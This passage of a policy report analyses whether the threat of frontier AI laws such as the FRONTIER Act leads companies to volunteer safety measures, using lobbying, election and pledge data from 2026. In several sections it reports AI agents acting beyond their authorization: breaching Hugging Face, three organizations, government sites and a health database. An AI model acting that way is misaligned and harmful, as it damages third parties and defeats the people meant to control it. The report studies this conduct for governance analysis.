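A firm that stops volunteering has not necessarily started to lobby, and neither study of the two programs measured lobbying spending. Climate Challenge suggests that firms can volunteer and lobby at the same time. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, helped create the program, and its president promised more voluntary programs "while opposing government and international mandates". The institute's members had more than twice the odds of joining early. For these utilities, volunteering seems to have been part of a campaign against a law, and a study that counted only who joined would have recorded it as restraint.

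Membership figures also cannot separate the parts of a threat that the models treat differently. A large environmental group can organize more cheaply, but it may also make a law more likely to pass and push for a stricter one. In the running example, making a law more likely can end voluntary effort or bring it back, depending on how likely the law already was. To find these turning points, a researcher would need to follow the same issue as the chance of a law changed, and record both firms' voluntary effort and their spending to stop the law.

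## How likely, strict and easy to block AI rules are

Frontier AI comes close to allowing that kind of study. During 2026 the chance of a law passing changed several times while the issue stayed the same, and the companies reported their lobbying spending in federal disclosures every quarter. The values below for strictness, probability and organizing cost are estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of two.

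### Laws that companies can no longer head off

Voluntary effort can preempt only a law that has not yet passed. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

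These laws have already passed, but companies can still try to weaken them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with one based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

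### How strict the threatened federal law is

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It places heavier duties on larger developers. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
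|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion in 36 months | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to assess its safeguards |

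Breaking these rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Defying the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The outside verifier would apply a fairly lenient standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 100 and carries a risk worth 60, and a precaution costing 5 would cut the risk to 20. The model would pass without the precaution, but the regulator in the running example would require it because it prevents 40 of harm at a cost of 5.

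Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) connects the bill to a breach that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not have applied to the breach, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach under the FRONTIER Act, which counts any loss of control over a frontier model as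 a critical safety incident.

The routine duties in the FRONTIER Act probably amount to a strictness of 0.2 to 0.4 on the running example's scale, where effort of 0.5 is best for society. The emergency orders do not fit on that scale, because they would cost a company nothing in most years and a great deal in a bad one. Strictness may also be rising. Politico reported in November that Trahan was adding audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

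### The chance of a new law

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republican senators to pass a law that President Trump is willing to sign. To overcome his veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

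In Baron's model, an industry has to satisfy only the legislator whose vote decides the outcome. For AI rules, that person is either the Republican senator fourth most willing to support them or Trump, and public alarm matters mainly if it moves one of them. Trump's administration asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On September 29 he announced an accord in which six companies promised to regulate themselves.

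A law could still pass because it has support in both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, and a new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties. But the bill never left committee in the outgoing Congress, which ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may then go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

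The table's estimates for each venue are judgments from the evidence in this section, and nobody has published a forecast to check them against.

| Venue and rules | Chance that the rules bind | Plausible range | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, laws already passed | Close to 1 | 0.85–1 | Federal override, lawsuits |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | 1 | None | How hard the Commission enforces them |
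| At least one more state frontier law by the end of 2027 | 0.8 | 0.6–0.95 | Federal override, pressure from the White House |
| Federal law with audits and incident reports by the end of 2028 | 0.25 | 0.1–0.45 | Trump's position, the dispute over state laws |
| Federal power to halt a model by the end of 2028 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.3 | Another serious incident |

The estimate for the states is high because many legislatures can act and a company has to block bills in all of them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 (about 12 percent) became law. If four states each had an independent 12 percent chance of passing a frontier safety law, the chance that at least one state passed one would be 40 percent. With ten states it would be 72 percent. The count covers AI bills of every kind, and frontier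 bills may be easier or harder to pass. State outcomes are also correlated, so the true chance is lower than this calculation suggests. But the November elections raised the chance in many states at once. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships.

### What a campaign costs advocates

Advocates for AI rules are campaigning, so in the model their organizing cost k can be no higher than their average gain from a campaign, ρ(M − V). With a chance ρ of 0.25, a strictness M of 0.3 and no voluntary effort V, the limit is 0.075. If companies have already done half of what the law would require, the limit is about 0.04. The cost could be higher if some supporters campaign for reasons the model leaves out, such as building a movement for later fights. But the evidence on money and public opinion suggests that k is below the limit and falling.

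Advocates of stricter AI rules have far more money than groups of their size usually raise. Public First, a political funding network on their side, spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Part of this money came from the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on the condition that none of it fund election work, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which relays an investigation by The Intercept.

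Anthropic's money could lead advocates to campaign even if its competitors had adopted substantial voluntary measures, as in the running example, where a firm that wanted the law paid part of the advocates' costs.

Incidents also lower k, because advocates no longer have to persuade legislators that the danger is real. OpenAI called the July breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer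 protection and competition agency, later sent both companies civil subpoenas for information about safety incidents.

The July breach more likely drew attention to work already under way than produced new bills, though that attention still saves advocates money. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of their proposal in early June, and the final text of the FRONTIER Act is dated July 22, a day after OpenAI's disclosure. Two days is very little time to write a bill like the Kill Switch Act.

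Public opinion has moved the same way. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. These answers overstate the demand for frontier safety law, because many voters were thinking about data centers and their electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers, and none voted on audits of frontier models. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted shortly before the election that AI did not yet rank high among the issues deciding people's votes.

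A range of 0.01 to 0.05 for k seems reasonable, with most of the probability near the lower end. Much of the cost of entering politics has also already been incurred. Public First has its donors and staff, and Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the legislators behind Colorado's and California's AI laws, are entering the House.

### What companies spend and what it buys

Lobbying by AI companies is growing quickly from a low base. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. These add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the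 difference to the companies' different accounting methods. By POGO's count, spending rose 61 percent in a year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

These sums are small next to what the companies could lose. OpenAI's lobbying spending for the quarter would cover less than two days of the maximum penalty for one violation of the FRONTIER Act. At Anthropic's record rate, three years of lobbying would cost about $25 million, or 0.25 percent of the $10 billion in development spending that puts a company in the top tier. Companies could easily afford more lobbying if it would reliably stop a law.

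The filings do not show whether the companies supported or opposed the policies they lobbied on. Anthropic's topics include child safety, export controls on chips, and a bill to make data center developers pay for their electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, and safety oversight. It also sought antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, which resembles the policy Maxwell and colleagues recommended.

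The AI industry has spent money in elections on both sides of the debate over strict AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen back Leading the Future, the main network opposed to such rules. It spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. On the other side, ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First won.

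Neither record is strong evidence of how much money influences elections. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that in the competitive races, most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups went to losers. According to HR NEWS, Matt Sledge of The Intercept calculated that only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Both networks preferred primaries, where a little money can make voters aware of an unknown candidate.

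Opponents of strict rules had their clearest success in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so the result does not show that money decided the race. Leading the Future also lost support over the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift to the network, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, left in October.

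In the largest bet of the general election, two committees, one of them Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, but he later came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

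A White House letter can sometimes do more to stop a state AI bill than an advertising campaign. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lobbying reports would show no company spending on blocking it. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

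Most of the difficulty of passing an AI law in Congress comes from the rules. If the companies stopped lobbying tomorrow, advocates would still need four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Lobbying may therefore cut the chance of a federal law only from about 0.35 to 0.25, compared with 0.8 to 0.3 in the earlier illustration. This is the least certain estimate in the section, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying. Companies also have influence without lobbyists, as the Utah letter suggests. Their record in the states is mixed. They helped weaken Colorado's law, but Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

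### One federal law in place of many state laws

A company that cannot win in every state can ask Congress to stop the states from acting. Lawyers also call this preemption, but this report calls it federal override. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes repeated defeats for the idea. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some of those laws. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to displace state laws.

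Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state rules on frontier models for three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act replaced the freeze with a narrower ban on new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the ban was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan released a revised outline that replaces the ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep stricter laws.

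A federal law to regulate AI companies would need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it, and so would one to override state AI laws. A Democratic House is unlikely to pass a bill that removes strict state laws, and Trump is unlikely to sign one that adds federal duties and leaves the state laws standing. Each side can block the other's preferred bill, which is a large part of why the estimated chance of a federal law is only about one in four.

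### Why some companies ask for regulation

Some AI companies support laws they might be expected to oppose. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Anthropic funds the campaign for stricter rules. The models provide two explanations that do not depend on good intentions. The companies may want a law that raises their rivals' costs, or one mild federal law to replace many strict state ones.

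The design of the FRONTIER Act fits the rivals' costs explanation badly, because its burdens fall mainly on the companies asking for rules. Suppose that the law covers four of the ten competing firms in the earlier example and raises their unit costs equally. A covered firm would gain only if its nine rivals' costs rose on average about 11 percent more than its own, but they rise only a third as much, so it loses. For it to gain, the other three covered firms' costs would have to rise more than 3.3 times as much as its own.

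The explanation is stronger if the small firms are not real competitors. With only the four covered firms in the market, a firm gains when its rivals' costs rise a third more than its own. A company could be in this position if it already runs the tests and publishes the reports the law would require and its large rivals do not. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also make it hard to extend the burden to newcomers, because it lets the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. A well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue would stay out of the upper tiers however much it spent.

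The running example can illustrate the other explanation. Suppose a law in one state effectively binds a company everywhere, because the company runs one safety program for all its customers. A strict state law requires effort of 0.5, at a cost of 0.25, and each state has a 12 percent chance of passing one. A federal law would require effort of 0.3, at a cost of 0.09. The table shows the company's expected cost when three states are considering a law, when four are, and when one has already passed one.

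| State laws | No federal law | Federal law that overrides the states | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states considering one | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Four states considering one | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| One state has already passed one | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The company prefers no federal law when three states might pass their own, but with four it asks for a federal law that overrides them. In both cases it should oppose a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, because it would pay for the federal duties and still face the state laws. Once a strict state law exists, a floor adds no further cost, while federal override saves the company a great deal. A company that fears state laws should therefore want national rules more as more states act, and lose interest if those rules would no longer replace state laws.

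Trade groups have behaved in roughly this way. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said on December 1 that what matters is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Yet CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act in July, when the bill still overrode state laws. One reason may be the bill's strictness. Its audits, daily penalties and emergency orders go beyond what SB 53 requires, so a company would gain from the exchange only if it expected future state laws to be much stricter than the present ones.

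The exchange explains little about Anthropic, since the network it supports spent $15 million backing the legislator who wrote New York's law and also helped elect the legislators who wrote California's and Colorado's. A company that wanted to escape state laws would hardly do that. Its behavior fits equally well with a wish to raise rivals' costs and a sincere belief that the industry needs rules. The laws it supports cannot show which motive it has, unless it backs one that would clearly cost it more than its large competitors.

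OpenAI is the better test of the exchange because it asked specifically for national rules, ten weeks before Trahan turned the federal override into a floor. If OpenAI keeps supporting a mandatory law that leaves the stricter state laws in place, escaping those laws cannot have been its main reason. If its support weakens in 2027, the exchange becomes the more likely explanation.

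## What voluntary safety effort costs AI companies, and what the models predict

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 cost it money immediately, whereas its support for a national law costs it nothing until Congress passes one. In August it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In late September it paused most other work with its most capable models, and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, by its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and no law required either company to take these steps.

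### What a month's delay costs

Outsiders can only estimate the cost of a pause. Anthropic's finances are the best guide, because in October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the prospectus that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, 45 percent more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so growth slowed sharply over the summer. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers finding Anthropic's models weaker than those of OpenAI and others.

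Revenue growth of 45 percent a quarter is about 13 percent a month. If delaying a new model by a month also delayed all of Anthropic's revenue growth by a month, revenue in every later month would be about 12 percent lower, or $650 million lower at the third-quarter level. This estimate is probably too high, because customers would keep using the old models in the meantime. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that the company's revenue depends on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. From December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, whether or not it is training anything.

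*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a second estimate, using a formal model of a race between three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use on making models more capable. Faster research brings a company's most advanced system forward and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. In the main calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that arrives one month after two rivals that arrive together loses about 2.7 percent of the value of its stake. If all three arrive a month later, their odds don't change, and each loses only 0.25 percent because it receives the same money later.

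Delaying alone therefore costs about 11 times as much as delaying together. CBS News expects Anthropic's value to exceed $1 trillion (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). At that value, a month's delay would cost about $27 billion alone and $2.5 billion together. These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Gan set the value of a head start so that companies in the model would spend half their computing power on research, rather than measuring it. The main calibration also assumes that racing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25 percent, the same method puts the cost of delaying alone for a month at about 0.6 percent of the company's value, or $6 billion, which is a little over twice the cost of a shared delay.

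Audits, published reports and incident reporting cost a company roughly the same whatever its rivals do, and they don't by themselves delay a model. The FRONTIER Act's routine duties are of this kind, so a company could head off most of the bill's requirements without slowing down.

The bill's emergency orders would require a pause. The maximum penalty for defying one is $10 million a day, or $300 million a month, which is less than half of even the $650 million estimate. A company could also face court orders and lose government customers, so it might well obey. But the models in this report assume perfect enforcement, which makes the threatened law look stronger on pauses than it is.

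### Pledges that companies can rewrite

Few of these measures are irreversible, unlike the smokestack scrubber in the running example. A pause stops protecting people when it ends, and a company can release a shelved model at any time. Published safety research comes closest to being irreversible, because nobody can withdraw a method that others have already learned. The most demanding promises, however, concern what a company will do later.

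Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

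The company had always kept the right to do this. According to an Anthropic employee's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, earlier versions of the policy included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the promise had seemed firmer. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, which has the same title, a reader recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

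The running example can show how much this matters. Suppose advocates think a promise of effort V will last with probability d, and that the industry stops paying for the effort if it drops the promise. A promise is then worth only dV to advocates, so the industry must promise more to keep them from campaigning:

V ≥ (M − k/ρ)/d.

The promise's expected cost is dV², or (M − k/ρ)²/d. A promise with a 50 percent chance of lasting costs the industry twice as much as sunk effort that satisfies advocates equally well. In the original example, with ρ = 0.8 and k = 0.05, preempting the law costs 0.191 and waiting costs 0.200. If the promise has at least a 5 percent chance of being dropped, preemption costs more than waiting, and the industry does nothing.

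Anthropic's pledge suggests that d could be far below 0.95. If a pledge is equally likely to end in any month while it is in force, and the average pledge lasts 29 months, the chance that one lasts two years is about 0.44. One pledge is a very small sample, and the company that made it is probably more committed to safety than most.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It separately lists recommendations for the whole industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Unlike the promise Anthropic dropped, the ones it kept have costs that don't depend on its rivals. The company has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident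 that its competitors are doing the same.

Frequent revision makes any single promise harder to rely on. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, after three revisions between September 2023 and May 2025. Advocates deciding whether to campaign in 2027 would have to guess what the policy will contain by the time a law could pass.

### What the White House Accord asks for

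The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is closer to Glachant's unenforceable agreements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the one-page document creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify what an auditor must test or, as Gan observes, require companies to publish what the auditors find.

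After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines suggest that some companies still had no auditor two months after signing. None of the dates has passed, so nobody can yet say whether the companies are keeping the Accord. Even after the deadlines, outsiders may learn only that the companies have hired auditors.

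*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April 2026 analysis of AI governance, argues that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, and that no institution can make them change, delay or withdraw a model. The last point is now somewhat too strong, because the European Commission gained the power to fine developers later that year. The Accord's auditors could improve on self-assessment if they can report freely to the board, but each company chooses its own auditors.

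In Glachant's model, someone must seek a law if the companies break their promise. Trump is badly placed to do that. He has called the Accord "morally binding", but his administration prefers a light regulatory approach, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. The credible threat comes from Democrats in Congress and from the states, and they did not sign the Accord or promise to hold off on legislation if the companies comply.

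### Whether competitors would slow down together

In September, Amodei called for companies to slow frontier model development together. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1, the company commits only to hosting outside evaluators and leaves slowing down to the industry as a whole. In the filing, Anthropic also presents using AI to build better AI as the core of its business, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this.

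*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if this risk is low and slow down if it is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

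Suppose, for example, that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, while keeping capabilities to the pace of safety would raise them by only 10 percent. Pacing is then more profitable for the two firms together only if racing carries a disaster risk above 10 percent a year, assuming the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Below that level, even firms that trusted each other completely would race.

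Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats builds a longer lead before its rival notices. AI companies keep unreleased models, so Anthropic's promises to match its competitors will be hard to act on until somebody can see what those competitors are building. The Accord's audits could help, but only if the auditors shared what they learned.

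In Gan's model, one company acting alone achieves little. If it cuts research to the level that would be best for the three together, its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three had to make the same cut. Companies also do much more research when they have more rivals. Two companies would use 11 percent of their computing power for research, three would use 50 percent, and four 95 percent, the most the model allows.

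The Accord covers five companies that develop frontier models, plus Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. No Chinese developer signed it. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) creates a further difficulty, since anyone can go on using and improving the model after its developer pauses. In Gan's model, complete openness would solve the problem. If every company published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. Gan adds that real releases don't have this effect because they come late, leave some research secret and reach foreign rivals.

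A pause by American companies can last only as long as their lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country that pauses has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This result largely follows from the calibration, which assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, but it illustrates why the length of the lead matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and argues that the leader can pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. American companies' willingness to slow down may therefore depend on what Chinese developers do, which the threat of American law cannot change.

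### Models of AI developers without a law to head off

None of these models includes a law that companies could prevent by acting first. Gan applies his model to the Accord, but the model has no legislators or advocates. He finds that the Accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. Its audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to use more of their computing power for safety. In the model, if every company raised that share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would respond to the added safety by racing faster. With a common limit on speed as well, it would fall to 4 percent.

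Some models do include a law but treat it as given. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak minimum standard for the second company can lead the first to cut its own safety investment, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no law. A well-chosen standard can make the product safer and both companies better off, because it commits each to a level of effort that it could not credibly promise on its own. This gives companies another reason to ask for regulation, besides raising rivals' costs or escaping state laws.

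*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to comply with costly rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. In this model too, the rules already exist. No formal model from 2025 or 2026 appears to let AI developers make voluntary safety efforts to prevent a law, so the predictions below rely on models of polluting firms.

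### Why a pause is weak evidence of preemption

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not "quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. OpenAI's explanation does not mention regulation. The company's agents had already entered American government sites and an Australian health database without permission. A company would want to fix such a model even without a regulatory threat, because customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions.

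Existing law gives companies another reason for caution. They face the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and possible lawsuits, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 that people harmed by its models could sue. Innes and Sam had the same difficulty separating motives in the 33/50 program, where companies that joined also received fewer inspections. Companies also have a security motive, because tighter control over internal systems protects their most valuable secrets. They must also consider their employees, whose objections at OpenAI had already cost a political network $25 million.

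Timing does not separate these motives, because the same event strengthened all of them. The July breach of Hugging Face gave OpenAI technical reasons to pause, attracted investigators, upset staff and customers, and drew attention to the FRONTIER Act. The threat of a law and voluntary effort therefore rose together over the summer, whether or not the threat caused the effort.

The content of a safety effort is a better guide to why a company makes it. In the running example, an industry never volunteers more than the law would require. OpenAI's pauses went further than the routine duties in the FRONTIER Act, which would let a company keep training while it reported an incident. Preemption alone therefore cannot explain the pauses, unless OpenAI feared a much stricter law than the one before Congress.

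The November elections are a cleaner test because they raised the chance of new laws without a new accident. The White House and the companies set their first deadlines for the Accord a month later. The models would predict this, but companies that had signed an agreement in September would have needed deadlines anyway. The evidence would be stronger if a company with no recent incident made a promise in early 2027 that went beyond the Accord, then dropped it if the bills failed.

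### Putting AI values into the models

The table applies the estimates from the last section to the running example. It uses k = 0.02, toward the lower end of the estimated range, in every row except the second.

| Threatened law | Chance of passage ρ | Strictness M | Organizing cost k | Effort needed to keep advocates out | Most the industry will volunteer | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
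| Federal audits and incident reports | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.15 | Companies volunteer nothing and advocates campaign |
| The same law, costlier campaign | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Companies volunteer 0.10 and advocates stay out |
| State law stricter than California's | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.32 | Companies do no more than existing law requires |
| Federal limit on development speed | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.06 | Companies volunteer nothing and advocates campaign |

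The first row is the most important and the most robust. With k = 0.02 and M = 0.3, the industry makes no voluntary effort at any probability between about 0.10 and 0.85, the whole plausible range for a federal law. Companies would rather lobby, because lobbying still costs them little. An organizing cost above about 0.04 would restore voluntary effort, as in the second row, but the true cost is probably lower.

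Even the second row assumes that companies cannot take their effort back. If a promise has only a 0.44 chance of lasting, companies would have to promise an effort of about 0.23 to keep advocates out. Their expected cost would be about 0.023, slightly more than if they waited for the law.

The third row assumes that California's law already requires an effort of 0.2 from every company, and that another state has a 50% chance of passing a stricter law. Both the 50% and the level of strictness are guesses. If the other state simply copied California, the new law would cost a company almost nothing, and the company would have no reason to volunteer more effort or to fight the law.

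In the fourth row, effort means slowing down, which costs a company 11 times as much if its rivals do not slow down too. If the companies could slow down together, they would volunteer up to 0.19 instead of 0.06, only about half of what advocates would want. An antitrust exemption would therefore help, but the threat of a law would still not be enough to get them to adopt a common pace.

Glachant's condition applies to the Accord. The threatened federal law costs the industry 0.25 × 0.09, or 0.0225, on average. This is 9 percent of the 0.25 that the best law would cost, which corresponds to a welfare weight λ of about 0.09. On the running example's scale, the strictest promise that the companies will keep is

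V = 0.5·√(δλ).

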